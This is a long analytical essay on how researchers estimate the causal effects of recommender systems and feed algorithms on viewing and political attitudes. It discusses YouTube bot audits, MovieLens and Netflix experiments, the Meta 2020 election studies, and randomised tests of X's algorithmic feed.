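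A study of more than 4,000 products found that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. It used logs from 2013 and 2014 and assumed that visitors who arrive in a sudden surge resemble the usual ones. If people who arrive because of a television programme are less inclined to browse, the study will underestimate the share of clicks that recommendations cause. Still, the estimate fits reasonably well with a randomised test that the paper cites, in which recommendations on a Latin American shopping site raised page views per user by 5–9%.

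### Bots that copy a real viewer

The concern about YouTube is more about which videos people watch than how many. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the recommender's part in partisan viewing from the viewer's. It used 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, chosen from the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 came from people who watched almost nothing but centrist channels and 93 from viewers of far-right channels. Far-right viewers' histories made up only 1.12% of all histories, so a random sample would have contained hardly any.

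For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos in order, which gave the recommender the same information about all of them. Then they parted ways. The control bot went on to the person's next 60 videos. One of the others always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the first 30 videos there, and the last picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers define the viewer's preference as

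$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

where $y^{\text{expr}}$ is the partisanship of what the control bot watched and $y^{\text{alg}}$ the partisanship of what a bot following recommendations watched. Every video gets its channel's score. Scores average zero with a standard deviation of 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. If the person's own videos average 0.15 and the bot's average 0.06, the method assigns the difference of 0.09 to preference.

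The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the real viewers. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in a person's history. In the paper's regression, each far-right video watched in the first phase widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 of them widened it by at least half a standard deviation. The paper also treats the regression's positive intercept for all three rules (0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random one and 0.047 for the homepage) as confirmation that recommendations moderate what people watch. This is weaker evidence than the far-right coefficient or the comparisons within each group of viewers. As the equation is written, the intercept is the predicted gap for someone who watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first phase, and hardly anyone in the sample fits that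 description.

In a second experiment, bots watched videos that a far-right viewer had watched, then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and the homepage took longer to adjust if the far-right history was longer. A viewer whose views change can apparently change the sidebar's recommendations fairly quickly by watching different videos.

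The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the panel didn't cover phones, and the results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of borderline content. These are ordinary limitations, and I worry more about what the comparison leaves out.

Comparing a viewer with a bot that picks videos at random can make a recommender look like a moderating influence even when it increased his far-right viewing. Suppose 3 of the 15 videos on his homepage are far right, and he chooses one of those 70% of the time. Without the recommender, he would have had to look for such videos himself, and they would have made up 40% of his viewing. The recommender has therefore raised his far-right viewing by 30 percentage points. A bot picking at random from the same homepage lands on a far-right video 20% of the time, and the method attributes the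 50-point gap between the bot and the viewer to his preference.

This can happen because the control bot replays choices that a person made with recommendations on the screen. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare a person who used the recommender selectively with a bot that always followed it, so neither shows what a person would watch without a recommender. Their results are evidence against the claim that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards extreme content, but they don't support the paper's broader conclusion that viewing mostly reflects individual preferences, because a recommender can also affect viewing by making it easier for people to find what they like. Bots can't be tempted, bored or persuaded, and this difference from people also gave rise to the amplification paradox.

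One remedy is to let people choose what they watch. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), participants on a YouTube-like site watched or skipped a first video and then chose the next from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions had the same political slant as the video they had just seen; for others, the suggestions were evenly split. The experiment shows how people choose from a set of suggestions, but only over a session of up to five videos.

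### Noticing a film and expecting to like it

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) used MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation service, to separate two possible effects of a recommendation: making someone notice a film and changing how good they expect it to be. MovieLens doesn't show films. People look there for something to watch, watch it elsewhere and come back to rate it.

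The researchers randomised films instead of people. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with similar predicted ratings. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set. The three sets of 250 films were therefore about equally suited to the user's tastes.

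Films in the control set got no special treatment. Those in the exposure-only set could appear in a survey that showed the title and poster and asked users what rating they expected to give and how sure they were. This made users aware of the film without giving them any information from the recommender. Films in the recommendation set could appear both in the survey and among the eight "top picks" on the homepage, with a predicted rating. The analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

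The table shows how many films people watched per 1,000, including only the groups of three in which the site had shown at least one film. The stricter measure counts a film only if the user had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a viewing date within the study.

| Measure of watching | Control | Exposure only | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter measure | 12 | 14 | 32 |
| Any new rating | 12 | 23 | 36 |

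On the stricter measure, people watched 32 recommended films, 12 of which they would have watched anyway. Noticing accounts for 2 of the others and the recommendation itself for 18, so together they caused about 63% of the viewing. If any new rating counts as watching, the total changes little, but noticing accounts for 11 films and the recommendation for 13. The stricter measure is probably better, because seeing a poster in a survey may remind someone to rate a film he saw years ago.

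It is less clear that the 18 films reflect changed beliefs. On average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on how sure users were about a film or on how close their expected rating came to the site's prediction. Among users who had been most uncertain, it had tiny effects, reducing uncertainty by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moving expected ratings about 0.055 points closer to the prediction on a scale that runs to 5. Aridor and colleagues note that the test is conservative, because anyone persuaded enough to watch the film dropped out of the second survey.

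Recommendations also raised the chance that a user visited a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%, while exposure alone had no effect. But a top pick came with a link, which the survey did not offer, and could reappear on the homepage over repeated visits. Convenience and repetition may therefore explain some of the 18 films better than anything the user learned.

There is another difficulty, which comes from randomising films within one person's list. Imagine a user who would have watched three films from each set if the site had recommended nothing. With recommendations, he watches five from the recommendation set and two from each of the others. The experiment compares five with two and finds three extra films. The true effect on the recommended set is two, because the recommended films displaced some of the control films, and his total is nine either way. So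 the experiment may overstate how much a recommendation adds to a film's audience, and it can't establish whether people watched more films overall. (The participants were also volunteers who had each rated more than 100 films, and the researchers relied on their reports of what they had watched.)

### What Netflix gains from recommending

Netflix can see what people watch, and two papers by its researchers use that data to answer different questions. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, ask how much viewing would fall if Netflix replaced its recommender. They built a model of what a subscriber watches on a given day. In simplified form, the probability of choosing title $j$ is

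$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(\text{taste}_j + \text{bonus}_j)}{1 + \sum_k \exp(\text{taste}_k + \text{bonus}_k)}$$

The model estimates a user's taste for each title from what he has watched before. The bonus is the appeal a title gains from being recommended, and it is zero for titles that Netflix doesn't recommend to him. The 1 in the denominator stands for watching nothing on Netflix that day.

To separate users' tastes from the boost a recommendation gives a title, the researchers needed cases in which similar users got different recommendations. Netflix's software creates some of these cases because it deliberately varies its recommendations to learn from the results. The researchers assume that, among users with the same recorded characteristics and history, the remaining differences in recommendations are as good as random. They estimated their model on about 2 million American users over five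 weeks in early 2025.

The researchers tested the model's predictions in a five-week experiment with eight arms of about a million users each. Each arm made one category of title, such as films or unscripted shows, more visible by putting those titles in place of a random selection of others. The researchers then measured where viewers went. If a group of series loses 100 views when it becomes less visible, and a particular film gains 5, the diversion ratio to that film is 5%. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental ones.

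According to the model, engagement (here, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day) would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to a standard method from around 2015, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it chose recommendations at random. These drops are much smaller than the 75% of viewing once said to come from recommendations, although the figures measure different things. Most people whose recommendations got worse would presumably still find something to watch.

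The effect on what users watch could be larger. The popularity ranking would concentrate viewing on fewer titles, raising a standard index of concentration (the sum of all titles' squared shares of viewing) by 42.5%.

No arm of the experiment switched recommendations off. The arms changed visibility about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, so the good match supports the model for modest changes more than it supports simulations that replace the whole recommender. The simulated random recommender also keeps the bonus, which the paper notes partly reflects users' trust in Netflix's suggestions. If random suggestions destroyed that trust, the loss would probably exceed 16%.

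The model also splits up the gap in viewing between users who get a recommendation for a title and average users who don't. Suppose that, without a recommendation, an average user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a certain thriller, and the users the software would target have a 10 in 1,000 chance. A recommendation doubles both chances, so the gap between targeted users who get one and average users who don't is 19 views per 1,000 users. Nine of these come from selection, because the targeted users were already more likely to watch. One comes from exposure, the gain an average user would get from a recommendation. The other nine come from targeting, because a recommendation adds ten views per 1,000 targeted users but only one per 1,000 average users.

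For a typical recommended title on Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues put selection at 51.3%, exposure at 6.8% and targeting at 41.9%, so the recommendation causes roughly half of the gap. But the large share for targeting depends on the model's assumption that each title's bonus is the same for every user, as in the thriller example. Under that assumption, keener users gain more views because they start from a higher probability. If keen viewers would have found the thriller by themselves, and so respond less to the recommendation, the model overstates the effect of targeting.

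### An item's appeal and its placement

Because of position bias, a title's viewing figures reflect both its appeal and where the software placed it. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix tries to correct for this. The method depends on recording, for part of the traffic, the probability with which the software selected each item.

Suppose a recommender shows a row of comedies with probability 0.8 on 100 visits by comedy fans, and with probability 0.2 on 100 visits by other people. Fans watch something on 50% of visits with the row and 45% without it. For the others, the figures are 15% and 10%. The row thus adds 5 percentage points in both groups. But most visits with the row are by fans, so comparing all visits with the row to all visits without it gives 43% against 17%, a difference of 26 points. To correct for this, each visit with the row is weighted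 by one divided by the probability of showing it, so the 80 visits by fans count as 100, and so do the 20 by others. Visits without the row are likewise weighted by one divided by the probability of not showing it. The comparison becomes 32.5% against 27.5%, which recovers the 5-point effect.

The Netflix team calls this gain irreplaceability and combines it with a measure of reach:

$$\text{incrementality} = \text{irreplaceability} \times \text{universality}$$

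Universality is the share of visits on which an item is eligible to be recommended. A competitive baking series might add 4 views per 100 visits when it is eligible, but be eligible on only 5% of visits, which gives 0.2 views per 100 visits overall. A broad comedy that adds 0.5 views per 100 visits when eligible, and is eligible on 80% of visits, contributes 0.4. The comedy is worth more to Netflix, although the baking series is much harder to replace for the people who like it.

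The team compared its estimates for homepage rows with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses. This may somewhat overstate the fit, because there were only 11 tests and the team tried several estimators before choosing one.

Incrementality measures what Netflix would lose if it removed an item and the recommender put the next best one in its place. It doesn't measure what the recommender adds. Suppose 100 people watch a film only because Netflix recommended it, and 90 of them would have watched the substitute instead. The film's incrementality is 10 views, even though the recommender caused all 100.

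### When past recommendations formed the taste

All these methods treat a user's taste as separate from the recommender, although past recommendations may have helped form it. The utility-based measure of amplification has the same problem. An operator can take today's tastes as given when predicting what a new policy will do next month, but not when estimating how much of a person's viewing over ten years is due to YouTube.

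The YouTube study can't separate users' own tastes from tastes they acquired from the recommender. The videos that train the bots and the videos that the control bot replays both come from people who had already been using the recommender, and the method counts any taste they acquired from it as preference. Netflix's model has the same problem, because it infers taste from viewing histories full of things that Netflix recommended. The eight random arms might have helped if the researchers had looked at what people chose after the five weeks, but they used the arms to check the model. Guo's team corrects for how the software selects items now, but also treats users' current tastes as given.

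Only the MovieLens design can answer the objection, and only in part. Any effect of earlier recommendations on a user's tastes came before the researchers divided the user's films at random, so it is the same on average in all three sets. The surveys also record what the user expected of a film before and after the site recommended it, so the researchers can observe part of how a taste forms. They found that watching a film changed what people believed about similar films, while a recommendation alone did not. So if recommendations shape later choices, they probably do so mainly by getting people to watch films. The experiment can't show what these users' tastes would have been without MovieLens, which had been recommending films to them long before the study began.

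A narrowing taste doesn't prove that a recommender influenced it. In the simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, people learn about films by watching them. Someone who enjoys a film expects to enjoy similar ones and is surer about them, so he picks another of the same kind. In one example, when a film is worth 0.5 more than expected, the viewer raises his estimate by 0.25 for the most similar films and by 0.125 for a less similar one. Over many choices, this narrows what he watches, even without recommendations. Adding a recommender made each simulated person's viewing more varied but made different people's choices more alike.

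Measuring a recommender's accumulated effect would require an operator to assign people to different recommendation policies when they join and keep them on those policies for years. Twitter kept its chronological control group that long, but the published study measured whose tweets reached people, not how those people's tastes developed.

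## Attributing changes in belief to a feed

A streaming service can log how long someone watched a film, but nobody has a comparable record of beliefs. To find out whether Facebook has changed Juan's feelings about the other party, researchers have to ask him. His answer also depends on his mood, the wording of the question and what he just heard on the radio, so he may rate the party 25 degrees on a feeling thermometer on Monday and 31 on Friday without having changed his mind.

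This variation is a problem because the effects are small. If researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people they need in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 63 people per group, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,570, and an effect of 0.03 takes about 17,400. If everyone also answers the same question beforehand, and the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the last figure drops to about 6,300. An operator can count clicks for that many people within hours, but surveying them is expensive, and some of them drop out.

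Beliefs also change slowly. Cunningham (2023), in an essay on Meta's election experiments, notes that affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over the roughly 40 years before 2020. That is less than 0.03 standard deviations a year, so an experiment lasting a few weeks could easily miss the growth even if feeds had caused all of it.

Social media feeds almost certainly didn't start the growth in American political polarisation, which began about 20 years before social media existed. From 1996 to 2012, polarisation grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio are other plausible causes. Even in a randomised experiment, such causes make people's answers vary more, which makes the feed's effect harder to detect.

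### A chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram

Meta worked with outside academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

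The new feed changed what people saw. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that content from sources on the user's own political side fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the Facebook feed, and content from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil posts fell by almost half, while the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. People also liked, shared and commented less.

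Their attitudes did not measurably change. The two groups had similar levels of affective polarisation, policy disagreement, election knowledge and self-reported turnout. Andrew Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023) that there was "limited evidence" that the changes on the platforms had affected attitudes and behaviour elsewhere.

Of two companion experiments on Facebook, one removed reshared posts and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Cunningham puts the effect on affective polarisation in all three experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.03 either side of the estimate. But people who saw no reshared posts in their feeds knew less about the news, by 0.07 standard deviations.

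The treatments were milder than "three months without the algorithm" suggests. On average, participants answered the attitude questions about six weeks in. Political posts made up around 14% of what the control group saw on Facebook, and Cunningham describes the experiments as cutting a person's exposure to them by 15%, which would take someone from 14 political posts in every 100 to about 12. That reduction would be unlikely to transform the person's opinion of the other party by November.

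Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media is probably 10 or 20 times what these experiments could measure, because social media has affected people for years, along with their friends and families. He admits this is a rough guess. Multiplying 0.03 by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or between a quarter and a little over half of the growth since 1978. He also claims the results are consistent with social media having caused all of the growth, which would take a larger multiplier, but he doesn't believe it did, mainly because of the historical trends. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) also disputes that the Meta experiments rule out moderate or larger effects on society.

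Another criticism concerns the baseline ranked feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that during the experiment Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from 3 November. So the control group's feed was not Facebook's usual one, and it changed partway through the experiment.

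This could account for much of the difference in exposure. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy news was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If that share were 10% in the chronological feed, it would be 5.9% in the ranked feed. Undoing a 24% cut would raise the ranked figure to 7.8%, only 22% below the chronological figure. That probably overcorrects, because the drop in untrustworthy news overlapped with only the last seven weeks of the 13-week experiment. The two teams also classified sources differently, and a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes after the election.

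Guess and colleagues replied in a letter published alongside the criticism, Courthouse News reported. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a reasonable caveat about other years and platforms, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking had changed during the study.

The criticism matters most for claims about exposure. The political scientist Kevin Munger, for example, took the experiment as evidence that the algorithm dramatically reduces untrustworthy content, but the reduction may be much smaller in an ordinary year. The null result on attitudes came from comparing a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had partly cleaned up, so it is weak evidence about the effects of the feed people had in, say, 2018.

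### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who already had it. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this setting to test the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off, without the company's cooperation.

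The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov who said they used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 76% said they used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks on average. The results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About 85% reported keeping to their assigned feed most or all of the time, so the intention-to-treat estimates are probably a little lower than the effect of using that feed.

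The algorithm changed the political views of people who had not been using it. Among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one gave more priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0).

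Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one changed each of these outcomes by one point or less, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The table gives the averages for all four groups, in per cent.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
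| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off moved it 0.02 in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second estimate rests on three times as many people, and its reported P value implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. That interval excludes values near −0.12, where the estimate would have been if switching off had reversed an effect as large as the one from switching on.

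Neither switch detectably affected partisanship or affective polarisation, though people's views about Trump's legal troubles did shift. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. News organisations supplied 11.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, a far larger difference. Seeing fewer news posts might have changed people's views as much as seeing more conservative ones did, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

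### Two explanations for the asymmetry

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off through the accounts people follow. If the algorithm shows someone posts from an activist who is new to him, he may follow the activist. When he later turns the algorithm off, his chronological feed contains everything the activist posts, so he doesn't get back the feed he had before. Lum and Lazovich's simulation showed how follower lists can carry the effects of past ranking into a chronological baseline, and the same thing may have happened to real people here.

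There is good evidence for the first step. The researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32), whereas switching the algorithm off made no significant difference. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts was also 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. This is close to a direct observation of the mechanism, but only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and presumably only about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed.

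The averages in the table also fit this account. They are similar for the three groups that had used the algorithm, whether people had just started, carried on or just stopped, and differ only for the group that stayed chronological. The figures for followed accounts fit less well. On the paper's measure of following conservative accounts, people who stayed chronological scored 8.0%, people new to the algorithm 11.7%, and people who had used it all along 9.8%. If the algorithm keeps adding conservative accounts to people's lists, its long-standing users should score at least as high as the newcomers. The gap may be due to chance, or the two groups may be different kinds of people.

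This second possibility is a problem for the whole comparison. The researchers randomised which feed people used during the study, but participants had chosen their starting feeds themselves, so the estimate for switching on comes only from people who had opted out of the default, and the estimate for switching off only from people who hadn't. Those who had opted out were slightly older, used X more often, and were more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% against 68%).

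Suppose that people who choose a chronological feed care more about what they read and react strongly when the algorithm fills their feed with activists, while everyone else scrolls past the activists unmoved. Switching the algorithm on would then affect the first group, but the algorithm would never affect the second. The results would look the same as they do now, even though no effect had persisted.

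Gauthier and colleagues tested this by reweighting their sample. If 63% of users on the chronological feed have degrees and 56% of users on the algorithmic feed do, counting each graduate in the chronological group as 0.89 of a person and each non-graduate in that group as 1.19 makes the groups match on education. The asymmetry remained after they matched the groups on the social and demographic characteristics they had recorded. They also used those characteristics to predict who would start on the chronological feed, and people with a high predicted chance didn't respond significantly differently from the rest. But weighting can only correct for what researchers have measured, and Gauthier and colleagues name a desire for control as a trait that might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

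No participant went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back during the experiment. But Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press summary, reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. Researchers could have tested this by moving a random half of the users they had switched to the algorithm back to the chronological feed for another seven weeks. If those users' answers had stayed more conservative, that would have shown that the effects persist, at least for people who prefer chronological feeds. To extend the result to everyone, researchers would have to randomly assign new users a starting feed and later switch half of each group.

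Persistence through followed accounts probably explains part of the result, since the changed follower lists are hard to dismiss. Applying the 0.12 figure to X's users as a whole would still be a mistake.

### Moving hostile posts

Affective polarisation didn't change in the Meta experiments or in Gauthier's, but it did in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who left X's algorithm on and changed the position of one kind of post. Stray, Baker and their co-authors also found that alternative rankings on three platforms reduced it slightly.

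Piccardi's team had a language model check every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds during the first three days, when the researchers changed nothing. For the next seven days, in an experiment with 727 people, the researchers moved hostile posts down the feeds of a random half. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, they took hostile posts that matched the user's own politics from other participants' feeds and added them to the user's feed.

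Adding hostile posts made people colder towards the other party by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79), slightly more than the 2.11 degrees of warming from moving them down. In short surveys placed in the feed itself, the changes were 3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 degrees colder. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, by 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by 3.7 points. The survey after the experiment no longer detected the emotional effects. About three quarters of participants hadn't noticed any change to X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

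The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The confidence interval for the 2.11 degrees implies a standard error of about one degree, which would give the experiment only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of two degrees. The researchers had planned for a 95% chance, based on a small pilot. Experiments with so little power tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only the larger estimates reach statistical significance. But two separate experiments moved attitudes in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

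Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by only 23% in the second, yet the effects were about the same size. The added posts may have had a stronger effect per post because they came from outside the user's usual feed, or the similarity may be due to chance, given how wide the intervals are.

The result doesn't contradict Gauthier's. Switching between X's two feeds changes the amount of news, entertainment, activism and other content all at once, and the effects of some of those changes may cancel out. Piccardi's team changed only the hostile posts, as far as possible. They compared X's ranking with one that X has never offered, so their results show what a ranking can do to people's feelings within a week, but not how much X's own algorithm has contributed to polarisation compared with a chronological feed. The final survey took place the day after the experiment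 ended, so the researchers don't know how long the change lasted.

### What switching off can and cannot prove

People have cited the Meta experiment as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect political attitudes. The argument goes like this:

1. People whose algorithm the researchers switched off ended up with the same attitudes as people who kept it.
2. If the algorithm had affected attitudes, switching it off would have undone the effect by the time of the survey.
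3. So the algorithm has no effect on attitudes.

The first premise is true if "the same" means "within a few hundredths of a standard deviation". There is no general reason to believe the second, although it sounds like common sense. Pupils don't forget how to read when their school closes for seven weeks, but that doesn't show that the school didn't teach them.

Write $Y(\text{past}, \text{present})$ for a user's average attitude, with $A$ for the algorithmic feed and $C$ for the chronological one. The total effect of having the algorithm all along, compared with never having had it, is

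$$Y(A,A) - Y(C,C) = [Y(A,A) - Y(A,C)] + [Y(A,C) - Y(C,C)]$$

Switching the algorithm off measures only the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect of past exposure that remains after the algorithm is switched off, which the experiment cannot measure because no participant has the history $C$. The conclusion follows only if the second bracket is zero.

Switching off an algorithm reveals only the part of its effect that fades before attitudes are measured again. Suppose the algorithm has moved an attitude by 5 points. If the effect fades by 20% a week once the algorithm is off, only about 1 point remains after seven weeks, and the experiment detects the other 4. If it fades by 2% a week, 4.3 points remain and the experiment detects only 0.7, which most surveys would miss. The accounts people follow could slow the fading, because they keep supplying the same kind of post. The effect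 may also last because people remember what they read or have convinced themselves of it.

An algorithm's effects on beliefs can persist after researchers switch it off, so a null result doesn't show that it never influenced anybody. An algorithm that never had any influence would produce the same result. The 2020 experiment can't distinguish the two cases because it had no group for which the researchers switched the algorithm on. A researcher quoted in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* makes a similar point: social media may have created polarisation in the past even if changing it now wouldn't do much to reduce it. For a legislator deciding whether to require chronological feeds, the effect of switching the algorithm off may be more useful to know than the effect of switching it on.

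Gauthier and colleagues see further support for the persistence account in experiments that paid people to leave a platform altogether, which also removes the accounts they follow. They cite one from 2018 in which a month without Facebook reduced political polarisation. Cunningham points out that the study's polarisation index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand one party's point of view or the other's. Without that question, the effect is half as large and no longer statistically significant. The study also found no significant effect on affective polarisation, so it gives the persistence account little support.

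### Small averages and close elections

About 21% of American adults say they use X, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Suppose a state has 5 million voters, 21% of them use X, and 10,000 votes separate the candidates. Suppose also that the algorithm changes the minds of 5.5% of these users about the Trump investigations, as it did in the group that started on the chronological feed, and that one in ten of them also switches candidate.

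If every user responds this way, about 5,800 people switch candidates. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by about 11,600 and the result flips. If only the 24% who prefer a chronological feed respond, the margin moves by about 2,800 and the result stands. Whether the algorithm changes the result therefore depends on whether the effect extends to people who were already using the algorithm, which Gauthier's experiment couldn't establish.

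The "one in ten" is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero. Partisanship didn't change in the experiment, and the effect on views of the investigations seems to have been concentrated among loyal Trump supporters, who were going to vote for him anyway. Gauthier and colleagues also expect smaller effects among people who rarely open X, and the 21% includes many such people. An average can't show whether the people whose views changed were undecided voters in a close state or committed voters in a safe one.

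A null result doesn't rule out an effect on an election either. Cunningham notes that Guess and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a change of 1.5 percentage points in vote choice. They could easily have missed a true effect of one point. In the same imaginary state, one point among 3 million Facebook users would be 30,000 votes, three times the winning margin.

When 10,000 votes decide an election, many things could each have changed the result, such as a rainstorm in one large city or a clumsy answer in the last debate. Someone who blames the recommendation algorithm may be right that the other candidate would have won without it, but the same could be true of the rainstorm or the debate answer.

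## When users get information from many sources

Facebook's recommender selects only part of Juan's information diet, which is all the information he takes in, including from his car radio and his brother-in-law.

Juan's other sources complicate any claim about the recommender's effect in four ways. Facebook may supply too little of the information he sees to change the overall mix much (dilution). When Facebook changes, he may move some of his time elsewhere (substitution). A single event may change every source at once, so that each source appears to have caused the event's effects (a common cause). And the effect of one source may depend on what another source shows him (interaction).

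### How much of the diet one feed supplies

Suppose a feed makes up a fraction $w$ of someone's diet, and the operator changes the share of hostile content in the feed by $\Delta q$. If nothing else changes, the hostile share of the whole diet changes by

$$w \times \Delta q$$

The difficulty is finding $w$. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a monitoring app that recorded American volunteers' Android phone use in 2023. At the start of the Facebook experiment, its 3,500 participants averaged 70 minutes a day on Facebook, 21 on YouTube, 15 on TikTok, 8 on Instagram and just under 4 on Snapchat. Facebook therefore took up 59% of their time on these five apps. If Facebook cut its hostile content from 10% to 4%, the hostile share across all five would fall by 3.6 percentage points.

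But these people spent 424 minutes a day on their phones, only 17% of it on Facebook. Measured against total phone time, the same cut lowers the hostile share by one percentage point. Neither denominator is quite right, because total phone time includes 75 minutes of games, which contain little news, and the five apps leave out television, radio and an hour of web browsing.

The researchers included only people who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day, so $w$ would be smaller for many other users. It also varies between platforms. In a parallel experiment on Instagram, the 2,768 participants spent 43 minutes a day on Instagram, almost as long on Facebook, 32 minutes on YouTube and 21 on TikTok. Instagram made up 30% of their time on the five apps. By Meta's records, 44% of the people who used Instagram enough to qualify for that experiment also used Facebook for at least 15 minutes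 a day. Only 17% of the people who used Facebook that much also used Instagram enough to qualify.

Time spent is also a crude measure of influence. If Juan spends five minutes reading a newspaper he trusts and an hour watching videos he forgets by bedtime, a calculation based on time gives the videos twelve times the newspaper's weight.

Seeing similar content elsewhere doesn't bias an experiment on one platform. If Juan sees 20 hostile posts a day, 4 of them on X, an experiment that removes those 4 correctly measures the effect of removing hostile posts from X for someone who still sees the other 16. A small effect wouldn't show that hostile posts in general hardly affect anyone.

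### When users take their time elsewhere

Suppose a user spends 60 minutes a day on a feed in which 10% of the content is hostile, so he sees 6 minutes of it. The operator cuts the hostile share to 4%. The user finds the feed duller and moves 10 of his 60 minutes to a new source, where 12% of the content is hostile.

He now sees 50 × 0.04 = 2 minutes of hostile content on the original feed and 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 minutes on the new source, or 3.2 minutes in total. The platform's log shows a fall from 6 minutes to 2, or 67%, but hostile content in his whole diet fell by only 47%. The log is accurate about the feed, but more data from the same feed would not reveal the 1.2 minutes he sees elsewhere.

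If the user had stayed on the platform for the full hour, he would have seen 2.4 minutes of hostile content. Leaving for 10 minutes lowers the platform's logged figure by 0.4 minutes but raises his total by 0.8 minutes.

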